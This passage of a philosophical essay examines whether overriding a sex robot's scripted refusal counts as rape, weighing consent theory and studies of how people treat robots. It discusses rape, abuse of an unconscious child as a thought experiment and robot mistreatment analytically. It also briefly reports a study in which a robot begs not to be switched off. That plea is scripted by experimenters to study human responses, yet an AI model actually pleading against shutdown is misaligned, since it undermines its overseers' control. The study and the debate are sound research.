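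Damiano and Dumouchel cite their 2018 article for the example, but they do not repeat that the act is rape or that it violates the robot. The harm they mention is to human conduct. If people hear that everything they do with robots is unreal, they may come to think their actions have no consequences, and nobody will study how the robots affect their behavior. Damiano and Dumouchel don't withdraw anything they said in the 2018 article, so one can't infer that they changed their minds. They may not have needed the stronger claim.

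Another passage in the same article creates more difficulty for the 2018 argument. Damiano and Dumouchel reply to the objection that robots are inert objects by saying that their claim concerns the dynamics that arise between robots and users and the roles that robots can play, not what robots are or how users perceive them. They also criticise roboticists who measure how social a robot is by asking its users. They think these roboticists treat a robot's sociability as a matter of how users perceive it, when it is a "distributed property" of the system that user and robot form together.

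The 2018 argument started from the fact that users tend to perceive robots as interlocutors and inferred a social relationship from it. By the 2020 standard, this perception could be at most a sign of the relationship, and something else would have to establish it. The first premise would need to be that some robots in fact coordinate affectively with their users.

The new premise is easier to test, and it avoids the odd result about the callous user, because a man can be caught up in affective coordination whatever he thinks of the robot. But it applies to fewer machines, and would exclude a doll that only plays a recorded protest. It also still concerns the robot's part in an exchange, and the unstated premise that forcing sex on any such party violates it still has no defence.

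Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald, a group of philosophers close to Damiano and Dumouchel, accept most of the argument but not its conclusion. In *Sympathy for Dolores* (2019), they cite the 2018 article and agree that people form robust social responses to robots. Damiano and Dumouchel in turn cite them in 2020 among the projects their own approach has encouraged. But Cappuccio and his colleagues speak only of "quasi-social relationships" with "pseudo-persons". They deny that robots have rights, and hold that mistreating a robot is bad for the person who does it but need not be bad for the robot. They call robots moral patients, but in a weaker sense than usual, since the obligations they have in mind need not be owed to the robot.

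Dumouchel's later remarks are also hard to reconcile with the claim that the robot is a victim. He told Huby and Ervas that he finds discussions of whether robots should have rights "meaningless", mainly because they distract people from urgent political problems. This doesn't strictly contradict the violation claim, because someone might think that a being can be wronged without having rights. But it would be a surprising remark from someone who believed that customers were about to start raping beings who could be wronged. The interview covers robots, emotion and violence at length but never mentions the rape option.

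He did make an argument about violence against images that might apply to robots, though he was not discussing them. He argued that people who smash an image of Christ in a church are attacking what the image represents, which is why they destroy some images and leave others alone. Applied to a robot in the shape of a woman, his argument would lead to Sparrow's position that the violence is aimed at women and the robot is only the image.

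### Synthetic ethics

In both articles, Damiano and Dumouchel discuss the rape option as part of a wider programme they call *synthetic ethics*. The name refers to the synthetic models that scientists build to study natural processes, and the programme extends this idea to moral questions about robots. Philosophers join the engineers while a robot is still being designed, observe what people do with it in experiments, and use what they learn to change the design or work out rules for its use.

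Damiano and Dumouchel contrast this with ethical theories that apply a finished set of rules to each new machine. They are inspired by Aristotle's idea of prudence, the practical wisdom of someone who pays close attention to a new situation before judging it. They would proceed project by project and write new rules when old ones don't fit. They also hope people will learn about themselves from the experiments, for instance how their choices and values change when they live with robots.

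The robots for autistic children show how this is supposed to work. Damiano and Dumouchel first redescribe the project by saying that the children have trouble with some parts of the mechanism people use to coordinate with each other, and that the robot uses another part, the children's spontaneous tendency to treat things as partners. The next step would be an ethical inquiry into what makes the relation between child and robot genuine and what precautions it needs. Kaspar, a robot used in such training, is partly controlled by a person or an external computer. Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that autistic children seem to interact more with Kaspar than with humans, but that it is still unclear why, and that the long-term effects of such robots are uncertain. Someone who follows the method would therefore approve of the project provisionally and keep monitoring it.

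Neither article contains a similar inquiry into the rape option, but Damiano and Dumouchel give some idea of one. They want designers to ask whether a robot strengthens the ties between people or lets its owner escape the difficulties of dealing with them into "an effortless world". A partner whose refusal has no consequences for the user is about as effortless as a partner can be. An inquiry would also have to establish whether the particular robot coordinates with its user at all, and whether men who override its refusals come to treat women differently. If the results were bad, the engineers could remove the option, or build a robot that shuts down when the user ignores its refusal.

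Damiano and Dumouchel had already condemned the rape option without any such experiment. It is reasonable to say that a prudent person doesn't need an experiment to recognise every bad idea, but Turkle could say the same about her own objections. To observe what the rape option does to people, researchers would also have to ask volunteers to use it. If the violation claim is true, they would be asking those volunteers to commit rape, and an ethics committee that took the claim seriously would have to refuse. To stay within the method, researchers would have to start by studying something milder, such as how people respond when a robot asks them to stop.

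## Do people really treat robots as a new kind of partner?

Damiano and Dumouchel's argument rests on the claim that users tend to recognise social robots as a new category of inter-actors. Elsewhere in their 2018 article they make the stronger claim that all social robots tend to reach a threshold at which, in the user's eyes, an object becomes a subject. As they read the research, children, teenagers, adults and the elderly all see these machines as neither alive nor not alive, and neither sentient nor not sentient.

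Treating a robot as a partner could mean believing that it has a mind, feeling something on its behalf, or behaving towards it as one would towards a person. Someone can do one of these without the others. For example, a man may believe that his neighbour's dog feels pain, but feel nothing when it yelps and kick it anyway. Most of the research measured belief or feeling, but the argument about the rape option also needs evidence about behaviour.

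### Owners of a robot dog

Damiano and Dumouchel cite a 2002 paper by Kahn, Friedman and Hagman for the phrase "neither alive nor not alive". The paper is about AIBO, a Sony robot dog that sold for about $1,500, could find and kick a ball, and learned new behaviour from how people interacted with it. The researchers read what owners wrote about AIBO in online discussion forums. Their 2003 paper on the same forums, *Hardware companions?*, covers 6,438 postings. Three quarters of the forum members described AIBO as a technology, 49% described it as lifelike, 60% credited it with mental states, and 59% wrote about a social bond with it.

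The first two figures add up to more than 100%, so some members must have described AIBO in both ways. One member wrote of caring about their AIBO, Spaz, "as a pal, not as a cool piece of technology", and counted him as part of the family. These descriptions are evidence of what members believe, or at least of what enthusiasts will write to each other. They support the view that people see AIBO as both a machine and a companion better than the view that people see it as neither alive nor not alive.

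The forum members seldom gave AIBO any moral standing. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports that only 12% of the postings did so, and even that figure includes postings that said AIBO could be blamed for something. So a majority wrote about a social relationship with the robot, but few wrote about it as something they could wrong. This is a problem for any argument that infers the violation from the relationship. But nobody had asked the members about morality, and owners of real dogs probably don't spend much time discussing dogs' rights on their forums either.

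Asking directly gives a very different result. In a later study, which Kahn and colleagues also describe, 76% of children granted AIBO moral standing, compared with 86% for a living dog. The five questions included whether it would be OK to throw AIBO in the garbage and whether it would be OK to destroy it. A child could answer no to both about an expensive computer, just because it would be a waste.

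*Social and moral relationships with robotic others*, which draws on the AIBO forum research, accepts that people often have quick, powerful social responses to robots, but calls the resulting relationship psychologically impoverished, especially from a moral point of view. The AIBO researchers did not conclude that owners had found a new kind of partner. Kahn later told The Christian Science Monitor, in *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*, that children's relationships with robotic pets would be "partially moral".

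### Robovie in the closet

The idea for the best study of the question came from a film scene in which a character shuts a robot in a closet. Rachel Severson, then in Kahn's laboratory at the University of Washington, was watching the film with her colleagues when they thought of turning the scene into an experiment. In 2007, 90 children from Seattle came to meet a robot called Robovie, according to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*.

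Robovie has a head, two arms and wheels. A hidden operator controlled it so that it could act more capably than any robot of the time could alone, and so that every child had nearly the same experience. The 90 children were split evenly between ages 9, 12 and 15. For about 15 minutes, Robovie chatted with each child, explained some coral in an aquarium, asked for help with a ball that was in its way, played a round of a guessing game and then asked for a hug. They had started another round, with Robovie guessing, when a second experimenter came in and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more.

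Robovie objected that this was unfair. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said that this hurt its feelings. As she led it away by the arm, it said that it was scared of the dark. A 50-minute interview with the child followed.

Some of the answers, as percentages of each age group:

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
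| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83 | 87 | 60 |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 |
| Robovie should be paid for its work | 50 | 50 | 24 |

Overall, 54% of the children thought it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet. Nearly all (98%) said the same about a person, and none said it about a broom. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which required a child to object to the act, even in a country where everyone did it, and to give a reason that concerned the robot's or person's welfare or fair treatment. The share of children who met all these conditions was 31% for Robovie and 74% for a person.

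These results are the strongest support for Damiano and Dumouchel's premise. Many children thought the robot could be their friend, and a fair number thought the experimenter had treated it badly and could say why they thought so. But when the interviewers asked whether Robovie was a living being, 48% said no and 14% said yes. Only the remaining 38% placed it in between or said it fitted neither category, which is how Damiano and Dumouchel say users in general see social robots.

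Kahn and colleagues suggested that robots might be a new kind of being, and compared asking whether Robovie is alive to asking whether an orange object is red or yellow. They called the suggestion highly speculative. A 2010 article by Severson and Stephanie Carlson, which Damiano and Dumouchel cite, had discussed a "new ontological category", but it too was about children. The category may be less new than it sounds. Most of the children thought that someone could own and sell Robovie, that it could be their friend, and that it could be treated unfairly, which is much the same as what people already think about dogs.

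The children's behavior is harder to interpret than their answers. They were friendly to Robovie, and 94% hugged it when it asked. But when the experimenter took it away, only about 4% said anything, although more than half told the interviewer afterwards that this was wrong. Children don't often contradict an adult in a laboratory, so their silence doesn't prove that they were insincere, but it does show how little we can infer about conduct from an interview.

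The psychologist Herbert Clark has argued that people who behave socially with robots are only pretending, much as an audience becomes involved with King Lear without mistaking the actor for a king. Kahn and colleagues replied that the children kept to their views throughout the session, even when interviewers pressed them, and that they behaved in line with what they said. They also cited a study in which Severson asked children aged 7 and 10 whether they had to pretend that Pleo, a robot dinosaur, could feel their touch. Children who thought Pleo had such qualities said they weren't pretending, but when asked the same question about a stuffed dog, children acknowledged that they were.

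The reply is convincing for children, but it can't be extended to the owners of sex robots, because the Robovie study had no adult group and the 15-year-olds were already more sceptical than the younger children. 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that someone at a computer was controlling Robovie, so most of them were wrong about what the robot could do on its own. An adult who has bought a robot, charged it and chosen its personality from a menu is much less likely to make that mistake, and much better able to pretend.

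### Hurting robots and feeling sorry for them

Researchers can't easily study how people mistreat robots, because they have to get someone to mistreat one. In one experiment, Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study with a robot in place of the person who seems to receive electric shocks. Every participant went up to the strongest shock, whereas about a third of Milgram's participants had stopped earlier. In another experiment, they gave people a hammer and told them to kill a small robot. People did, but how destructively they behaved depended partly on how intelligent the robot had seemed.

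Aike Horstmann and her colleagues used a gentler task in 2018. People worked with a small humanoid robot and then had the chance to switch it off. In some cases, the robot begged to stay on. A minority of the people who heard this left it on, and the rest took longer to switch it off than people whose robot had said nothing.

These experiments measured conduct, and they give Damiano and Dumouchel some support. A robot's protest can make people hesitate to switch it off even when they know it is a robot, and they wouldn't hesitate with a kettle. Still, most people switched the robot off anyway, and they hadn't expected it to protest. A man who selects a rape option has asked for the protest in advance, so these results may not apply to him.

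*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how robots affect people's feelings. In the study, 201 adults each watched one of three videos, about 35 seconds long. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the others, people laughed at a two-legged robot or a humanoid, and kicked and pushed it until it fell. Viewers of the two-legged robot and the humanoid rated their anger more than a point higher on the scale than viewers of the spider-like robot did.

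Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how human the robots looked. That probably explains part of it, but the videos also showed different acts. Kicking someone while laughing at him is bullying, and some viewers used that word. Pulling a machine apart can look like a test, and several viewers of the spider video thought it was one.

The written answers are more useful here than the ratings. One viewer found the video painful and said it was hard not to think of the robot as a living creature. Others felt bad for the robot but added that it had no feelings. Many wrote instead about the person kicking it, asking what sort of person would do that or whether he would bully a child next. People who answer like this have the feelings the argument predicts, but don't conclude that the robot is the victim.

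Yang and colleagues also asked participants how close they would be willing to get to the robot. Participants were quite happy to stand next to it (an average rating of 5.72), but far less willing to accept it as a buddy (3.24) or tell it a secret (3.19). They had only seen the robot in a short video, so the low ratings are weak evidence of how people would feel after months of living with one. The ratings also don't suggest that adults readily take an unfamiliar robot as a partner.

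Kuster et al., in *I saw it on YouTube*, showed 160 people popular videos of Boston Dynamics robots and of a Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner. Their results suggest that unexpectedly human-like abilities may matter more than looks in making people perceive a mind, while looks may matter more in attracting compassion. According to *Are We Ready for Sex Robots?*, owners have felt sympathy even for their Roombas and given them gifts.

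Another finding makes all this evidence harder to use. PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* reports experiments in which people attributed more mind to robots and corpses when someone harmed them. Ward, one of the researchers, suggested that when people sense a wrong, they assume it has a victim. If he is right, people who see a man force himself on a robot could see a victim because they disapprove of the act, and then the victim they see could not be offered as a reason for disapproving.

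### Judging the assault of a sex robot

Anastasiia Grigoreva, Joshua Rottman and Arber Tasimi have come closest to testing the case that Damiano and Dumouchel describe. In the four experiments in *When does "no" mean no?*, 2,104 American adults read about a person sexually assaulting a robot and judged that person. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) summarised each experiment in *Victim characteristics sway moral views on sexual assault of sex robots*.

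In the first experiment, 790 people read one of three descriptions of a sex robot. One gave the robot a human-like capacity for agency, another gave it a human-like capacity for experience, and the third described it only as a mechanism. They rated how much blame and punishment the perpetrator deserved, how vulnerable the robot was to harm, and whether it was capable of sexual consent. They blamed him more when the robot had either human-like capacity. In the second experiment, 389 people read about the case in a news article about a man and his sex robot, and the pattern was the same.

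Describing the robot as having agency, without any mention of feelings, was enough to make people blame the perpetrator more. In the second experiment, this effect was entirely explained by people thinking the robot could be hurt. Damiano and Dumouchel's argument is supposed to work without that assumption, so the participants reached a similar verdict for a different reason.

The other two experiments are worse for the argument. In one, 532 people read about an assault on either a "social" robot or a "sex" robot, and those who read about the sex robot assigned less blame and punishment. In the last experiment, 393 people judged assaults on a robot or on a human sex worker, in a setting where someone had or had not paid for sex. They judged the assault more leniently when someone had paid, and payment made a bigger difference when the victim was a robot.

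A sex robot with a rape option is bought for sex, so it combines the two features that made people least concerned. The purpose of a robot seems to affect how people see it, but Damiano and Dumouchel apply research on social robots in general to sex robots without asking whether it does.

However, these participants were not users. They judged a stranger's conduct in a story about a robot that doesn't exist, and the researchers warned that participants may not have taken it as seriously as a real assault. We also can't tell from their ratings of blame whether they thought the act was rape or just nasty.

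Koverola, Drosinou and colleagues (2020), in *Moral psychology of sex robots*, ran two similar experiments, with 172 and 260 people, using stories about someone visiting a bordello. Participants' disgust at germs was associated with their reactions to sex between humans, but not to sex with an android. This small result suggests that people don't judge the android simply as another human partner.

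Damiano and Dumouchel's article gives another reason to doubt that sex robots fit their premise. They discuss the "uncanny valley", the hypothesis that people like robots more as they look more human, until the resemblance is nearly perfect and people are suddenly repelled. They say this happens when a robot looks very human but doesn't move like one, and that people then refuse to interact with it socially. A sex robot with a silicone body and a moving head that is unable to walk closely fits this description. Buyers evidently aren't repelled, but they may be buying it as a doll.

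### What the owners think

Evidence about the people who own sex robots would matter most, but there is very little of it. *Sexual Interaction in Digital Contexts and Its Implications for Sexual Health* describes the community of users as fairly small and not very visible, so researchers often study owners of sex dolls instead.

Some of the research supports Damiano and Dumouchel. *Human–Robot Interaction and Sexbots*, a review of 40 years of literature, concludes that people use sex dolls and robots for companionship and friendship as well as for sex. If owners can treat a silent doll as a companion, they can presumably treat a talking one the same way. But a doll contributes nothing to the relationship, so people can evidently feel companionship without anything Damiano and Dumouchel would call affective coordination. The people who want a companion may also be different from those who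 want a rape option.

It is not obvious how a man who chooses the "rape option" regards his robot. He may think of it as a thing, and so see no more harm in the choice than in a violent video game. But someone who saw only a thing would have little reason to pay for its refusals. The man who pays for them wants a refusal that seems to come from a woman, and he could either pretend that it does, as people do with fiction, or half believe it. All of these men would choose the same option, so a researcher who recorded only their choices couldn't tell them apart.

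Evidence about chatbots shows that people can respond to a machine socially and still abuse it. *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, a review of the criminal uses of AI, cites research that found verbal abuse and sexual talk are common when people interact anonymously with conversational programs. People insult a program partly because it answers. So even if users treat sex robots as partners in interaction, they may not treat them well or think they should.

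### When users disagree

The 90 children met the same robot and heard nearly the same script, but their views of it differed. Kahn and colleagues sorted them into four groups. About a third rated Robovie highly as a mental, social and moral being. Another third gave it high mental and social ratings but were lukewarm about its moral standing. Another 28% were doubtful on all three, and a small remainder gave it moral standing but low mental and social ratings. There is no reason to expect adult owners to be more uniform.

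If each owner's view of his robot decided whether he had committed rape, he could keep the same act from counting as rape by thinking less of the robot. A manufacturer could encourage this by describing the robot as a mechanism, since a mechanical description was enough to reduce blame in Grigoreva's experiments.

Relying on what users generally *tend* to do avoids this result, but then Damiano and Dumouchel need to say whose tendency counts, and how strong it has to be. Fifteen-year-olds were less inclined than twelve-year-olds to see Robovie as a friend, and adults were less troubled by an assault on a sex robot than on a social one. Nothing in these studies comes close to the level of agreement that makes a banknote money, and the agreement is weakest where the argument needs it, on whether the robot has any moral claim. (Whether such a claim could come from people's attitudes at all,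 however widely they shared them, is a separate question.)

A user's view of the robot matters for judging him. If he believes the robot minds what he is doing and carries on anyway, he has shown that he is willing to rape someone. He hasn't shown this, or at least not in the same way, if he thinks he is operating a doll. But as with the poacher who shoots at a scarecrow, this is a fact about the man, and we can't infer from it whether the robot was raped.

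## Can there be rape where there is no one whose consent counts?

The definition of rape might settle whether an owner rapes his robot, even if his view of the robot can't. Rape is, roughly, sex without valid consent. A robot can't give valid consent, so it seems to follow, without any theory of emotion, that the robot is violated. But by the same reasoning, sex with a robot that says yes to everything would also violate it.

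### Eskens's puzzle

Eskens lists the conditions that most philosophers place on valid consent. The person must know the relevant facts and understand what she is agreeing to. She must agree voluntarily, without coercion or other undue influence. She must be able to understand the value and consequences of the act and weigh its risks against its benefits. She must also express her consent in words or conduct, because other people can't rely on a willingness she keeps to herself.

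In standard cases of rape, a person who could consent withholds consent. In other cases, one party can't consent at all. Eskens's examples are children, animals, and people who are unconscious, heavily intoxicated or severely cognitively disabled. Sex robots seem to belong in this second group. A robot that kicks and screams imitates someone who withholds consent, but it could never have consented.

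Eskens suspects that many people who think sex requires valid consent would still find it counterintuitive to rule out all sex with robots, so she looks for a morally significant difference between a robot and, for example, an unconscious woman.

Programming a robot to say yes doesn't make it someone whose consent counts. An utterance is consent only if the speaker already meets the conditions for consenting, and the robot doesn't. Eskens calls such performances "failed acts of consent, devoid of any normative force". She thinks a programmed refusal has no force either. If she is right, Frigid Farrah's protest doesn't change what the user owes to the robot.

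Eskens argues that being artificial doesn't make the robot different where consent is concerned. If only human consent counted, sex with animals would be permissible. If only the consent of organic beings counted, a woman would have slightly less say over her own body after getting an artificial hip. Being alive can't be what matters either, since nobody needs the consent of every living thing.

Or perhaps the difference is that sex doesn't harm the robot. On the account of harm that Eskens uses, an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Nothing can go better or worse for a being with no experiences, so nothing can harm a robot. Eskens accepts this but denies that it makes the act permissible. She imagines someone who has sex with an unconscious child, regards it as an act of love, leaves no trace and is never found out. By this measure the child is no worse off,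 yet the act is seriously wrong. (One could reply that the violation itself makes the child worse off, even if she never learns of it. But then harm doesn't require a bad experience, and the claim that nothing can harm a robot needs another defence.)

The example helps Damiano and Dumouchel a little. Critics can't refute the violation claim merely by saying that the robot feels nothing during the act, because the unconscious child feels nothing either.

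Eskens also considers whether robots are too far below the threshold of understanding that consent requires. She answers that understanding comes in degrees but valid consent doesn't. If two people are both too severely disabled to consent, having sex with the one closer to the threshold is no less wrong. So a robot's greater distance from the threshold can't by itself show that sex with it isn't rape.

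Eskens's own solution is that we need consent only from beings with moral status, which on the accounts she uses requires sentience or more sophisticated capacities such as self-awareness. The unconscious woman has moral status and the robot doesn't, so the lack of the robot's consent doesn't make it wrong for a man to have sex with it. Eskens applies this only to robots of the near future, and she leaves open that sex with them may be wrong for other reasons.

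The solution needs a small change because a corpse isn't sentient, yet most people would say that a man needs permission to have sex with one. Eskens could answer that a dead woman had moral status while she lived, and that her authority over her body continues after her death. The robot's body was never a living person's, so this change doesn't affect the conclusion about robots.

### A child and a sock

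Danaher noticed the same difficulty in 2014. If a robot can't grant consent, he wrote, any sex with it seems "trivially non-consensual". He added in a footnote that applying words like "consent" to an artefact might be a category mistake. He set the problem aside by using "robotic rape" only for sex with robots that signal non-consent.

This works for Danaher because he assumes that there is no victim and is interested in the user's character. It wouldn't work for someone who thinks the robot is the victim. Between people, a refusal shows that consent is missing, but consent can also be missing when nobody refuses.

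Mulert denies that sex with a robot is non-consensual, even in a trivial sense. In her view, *non-consent* is the absence of consent from an entity whose consent is morally required for the sex to be legitimate. A child can't consent to sex, so any sexual contact with a child is non-consensual and abusive. A sock can't consent either, but nobody would describe a man who masturbates with a sock as having non-consensual sex, and Mulert puts sex robots in the same category as the sock.

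Mulert and Eskens reach similar conclusions about robots without moral status, but they describe the act differently. Eskens calls sex with a robot non-consensual and then explains why this doesn't make it impermissible. Combined with the usual definition of rape, her description implies that some rapes are permissible, which is grotesque. Mulert's definition avoids this because it doesn't count sex with such a robot as non-consensual, and therefore doesn't count it as rape.

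Her comparison assumes that robots aren't moral patients, so it doesn't prove that the robot belongs in the same category as the sock. She says that if robots were moral patients, sex with them would no longer be a simulation. Damiano and Dumouchel could object that a sock doesn't talk, adjust its expression or draw anyone into an exchange. They would still have to explain why an exchange makes consent necessary, since chess programs also respond to their opponents and people play against them without asking for consent.

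Mulert still has to define a rape option. Since robots don't give or withhold consent, she defines it by what the robot simulates. She first considers robots that act out resistance, such as one that screams "STOP" when touched. Defining a rape option this way would repeat the main fault of the "no means no" rule, which presumes consent until someone objects. Under the later rule that "only yes means yes", sex is non-consensual unless the other person has affirmed it. But applying that rule to robots would mean that every robot that doesn't simulate a yes has a rape option, including simple models that can't speak.

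Mulert's final definition covers robots that have the technology to simulate affirmative consent but are designed not to. The three forms she distinguishes, incapacity, reluctance and resistance, are ways for a machine to represent a person who hasn't consented. She doesn't suppose that the machine itself has refused in any of the three.

Sparrow had already criticised a similar test in *Robots rape and representation*. If silence counts as refusal only in a robot that could have said yes, an onlooker would need to inspect the robot's processor to know what the act represented. Manufacturers would also have an incentive to leave the words of consent out of the robot's vocabulary, so that no use of it could count as rape. Mulert makes the restriction to keep her analysis focused, and she allows that the simpler robots may be problematic too.

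### What about the compliant setting?

Damiano and Dumouchel single out the rape option, but the robot can't consent under any other setting either. Suppose they are right that the robot is an agent and that forcing sex on it without its consent violates it. If the missing consent makes sex with "Frigid Farrah" rape, then sex with "Wild Wendy" should also be rape, and so should every other sexual use of a sex robot.

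English law also requires that the perpetrator had no reasonable belief in consent. An owner who has picked an eager personality from a menu knows that his choice produced the eagerness. If the robot's consent counts, he can't reasonably believe that he obtained it by changing a setting, so he meets this condition too.

Counting all sex with robots as rape would make many people would-be rapists. Eskens cites a study by Szczuka and Krämer in which 40.3% of 229 heterosexual men said they could imagine buying a sex robot within five years. Some may have had unpleasant reasons, but it is hard to believe they were all contemplating rape.

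Damiano and Dumouchel could accept this result and condemn all sex with robots. That would be consistent, but they criticise Turkle for that kind of blanket condemnation.

A better reply would draw on their theory of emotion, which doesn't require a hidden willingness behind the willingness a robot expresses. If sincerity is only consistency, a robot that consistently acts willing might be as willing as anything can be, and one that consistently acts reluctant might be reluctant. If willingness were enough for consent, using the compliant setting would be innocent and using the rape option would not.

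However, willingness isn't enough for consent. A woman may be eager for sex because someone has drugged her, and a man who knows this can't treat her eagerness as consent. The owner of a sex robot controls its expressions far more completely than a drug controls a person. If a man could make his wife eagerly agree to anything by turning a dial, he would never have her consent.

Mulert argues that a robot that negotiated beforehand would still only simulate consent, because the interaction would be predetermined and one-sided. She imagines a robot that imitates the negotiations used in consensual non-consent, in which people agree in advance to act out sex without consent. The robot would discuss its limits, agree to the scene and only then pretend to resist.

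Damiano and Dumouchel could also replace consent with something weaker, which doctors call *assent*. A six-year-old can't validly consent to a vaccination, but a good doctor still tries to win her cooperation and notices if she is frightened. Perhaps a user doesn't need the robot's consent but must stop when it shows reluctance.

This rule would separate the two settings, and it's a sensible way to treat beings that can't consent for many purposes, but it fails for sex. It's wrong to use a child or a dog sexually, even if they seem willing. When a being's consent to sex matters but the being can't give it, apparent willingness makes no difference. Damiano and Dumouchel would need to explain why robots are the one exception, with enough standing for users to rape them but not enough for their inability to consent to make all sex with them wrong.

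### Could a robot ever consent?

The difficulty would disappear if a robot could give valid consent in one setting and refuse it in another. Frank and Nyholm (2017), in *Robot sex and consent*, ask whether robot consent is conceivable, possible and desirable, and consider the arguments for and against each. Consent would become a legal issue if robots entered the legal community as "electronic persons". Much depends on whether consent requires free will and consciousness.

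The argument for counting a robot's consent is that if the robot can process information, evaluate its options and take a stance based on its own priorities, it may have enough of a basic kind of free will for us to regard it as consenting. A sceptic can answer that if the robot experiences nothing, it has no stake in what it decides. *Touching at a Distance*, an article on digital intimacy, calls the question unresolved and says that a full answer would require knowing what future technology will look like.

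Even the hopeful answer wouldn't help much with the robots in dispute. Consent counts only if it comes from someone who could have refused. A company that guarantees its robot will say yes has removed that possibility, so even a very sophisticated robot wouldn't be consenting on the compliant setting. If the robot could decide for itself, its owner would need its permission just as they would need a person's, and overriding its refusal might be rape for familiar reasons that don't depend on affective coordination.

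Sparrow isn't sure that raping a thinking, feeling robot would be as bad as raping a human being. He accepts that doing anything to such a robot without its consent would normally violate its autonomy. But he points out that robots won't reproduce or bond through sex and may not care about it, in which case raping one might be no worse than stealing from one. He also grants that a robot designed as a sexual companion might care about sex a great deal.

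David Levy, an early advocate of sex robots, has asked the reverse question of how a robot could tell whether a human consents. According to *Touching at a Distance*, he proposes treating a sexual violation by an autonomous robot as an accident, to be settled through insurance rather than in court. The article rightly finds this proposal worrying. But Levy evidently doesn't think that a robot can be a rapist just because it acts autonomously. If that kind of autonomy isn't enough to make a robot a rapist, anyone who claims that a robot can be raped has to explain why even less autonomy is enough to make it a victim.

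### A refusal made to order

The robot's "no" may not be a refusal at all, though the discussion so far has treated it as one that might or might not matter. When a woman refuses sex, she exercises her authority over her own body, and the man has to stop. An actress who says the same words in a play isn't telling her colleague to stop, because the words are part of a scene they both want to continue.

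It seems natural to conclude that the "no" of a robot with a rape option isn't a refusal, because it is designed to be overridden. An owner who stopped whenever he heard it would hardly be using the feature he paid for.

But a plan to ignore a refusal can't be what disqualifies it as a refusal. A slaveholder may arrange a household so that a slave's objections never have any effect. Her "no" is still a refusal, and the arrangement makes the wrong worse.

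The relevant difference between the slave and the robot is where the refusal comes from. The slave objects for her own reasons, and her master would prefer that she didn't. The robot's refusal results from a setting that its owner chose and can change, so it reflects his own preference.

This argument doesn't cover every possible robot. Sparrow notes that a robot might refuse sex because of a script or because its programmed responses combine in a way nobody anticipated. A robot that runs on a large language model could unexpectedly refuse a man who never asked for refusals. His preference wouldn't explain the refusal, and he might well feel that he had met resistance. On Eskens's account, this refusal would still be no more valid than a scripted one, because unpredictability doesn't give a robot moral status any more than it gives a slot machine moral status.

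A refusal could also force the user to stop, if the robot locked itself whenever it registered a no, as the Foundation for Responsible Robotics imagined. But some cars won't start until the driver passes a breath test, and we don't think a drunk driver who defeats the device has violated the car.

### When is a simulated act a real one?

Mulert treats the use of a rape option as a simulation, while Damiano and Dumouchel deny that it is one. An act can be both a simulation and a real instance of what it simulates. Two people who play chess on a screen move only images of pieces, but they make real chess moves, because a chess move is a change of position allowed by the rules and doesn't require physical pieces. A computer simulation of a storm is not a real storm, because a storm consists of wind and water.

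Crimes differ in the same way. Strikwerda, who asks when virtual acts should count as crimes, mentions several Dutch minors convicted of theft for stealing virtual items in the online games Habbo and RuneScape. One of the cases went to the highest court in the Netherlands. She also mentions a woman in Japan whom police investigated for "killing" an avatar in the game MapleStory. It makes sense to call taking virtual items theft, since players can lose control of something they had, even if it consists of data. Killing an avatar isn't murder, because murder requires a person's death.

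In sex with a robot, both bodies and the penetration are real, and only the other person is simulated. Suppose a man stages a burglary at his own house, where he lives alone. He breaks a real window, sets off a real alarm and carries out the silver. His neighbours would be right to worry that he is practising for something, but he hasn't committed burglary, because the house is his and he didn't need anyone else's permission. On Mulert's definition, a user who forces his own robot's legs apart is in a similar position.

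An assault on an avatar is almost the reverse, because the person is real but there is no physical contact. Danaher (2018), in *The Law and Ethics of Virtual Sexual Assault*, retells the best-known case, which Julian Dibbell reported in The Village Voice in 1993. In LambdaMOO, a virtual world where people interact through written descriptions, a character called Mr. Bungle used a "voodoo doll" program to take control of two other users' characters and force them into sexual acts. Nobody touched the women who had created those characters, but one of them was in tears when Dibbell interviewed her, and she said the incident had traumatised her.

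Danaher, in *The Ethics of Virtual Sexual Assault* (2021), argues that such acts are serious wrongs because they violate the victim's right to sexual autonomy and can cause significant harm. Michelle Cortese, a virtual reality researcher at Facebook and a survivor of sexual violence, described panicking and bracing for an assault when another user harassed her in a virtual room. Danaher also cites a survey of more than 600 users of virtual reality platforms, in which 49% of the women and 36% of the men reported sexual harassment.

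He doesn't think the wrong depends on harm, since legal definitions of rape and sexual assault rarely mention it. He answers the objection that virtual acts aren't real by arguing that people now live much of their lives through representations, which can have real effects. For example, an email from your boss can change your job. But in this chapter he largely sets aside characters controlled by a program, and he acknowledges that they might not be capable of being moral victims.

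Suppose a woman operates a sex robot from another room, seeing through its cameras and speaking through its mouth. She says stop, and the man carries on. He touches only silicone, but he has violated her sexual autonomy, much as Mr. Bungle violated that of the women in LambdaMOO. The next night, software controls the robot and produces exactly the same words and movements, and the man behaves as he did before.

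He may not be able to tell the two nights apart, because the exchange of expressions looks the same on both and he could be equally caught up in it. Yet on the first night someone wanted him to stop, and on the second there may have been nobody. If only the first night has a victim, the exchange can't be what makes someone a victim. To defend the violation claim, Damiano and Dumouchel would have to say that the robot is a victim too, and identify something about the robot itself that makes it one.

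### Does the claim cheapen the word?

Some people will object to the violation claim before considering any of these arguments. If overriding a recorded protest is rape "plain and simple", then something that feels nothing, and that its owner can reset afterwards, can be raped. A woman who has survived rape may reasonably resent the comparison. Sparrow worries that even discussing the subject philosophically may trivialise the real evils of rape, and he puts "rape" in inverted commas while examining whether it is the right word.

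Damiano and Dumouchel would reply that the trivialising comes from the word "fake". But their opponents don't have to call the act either rape or harmless fun. King, for example, called it neither.

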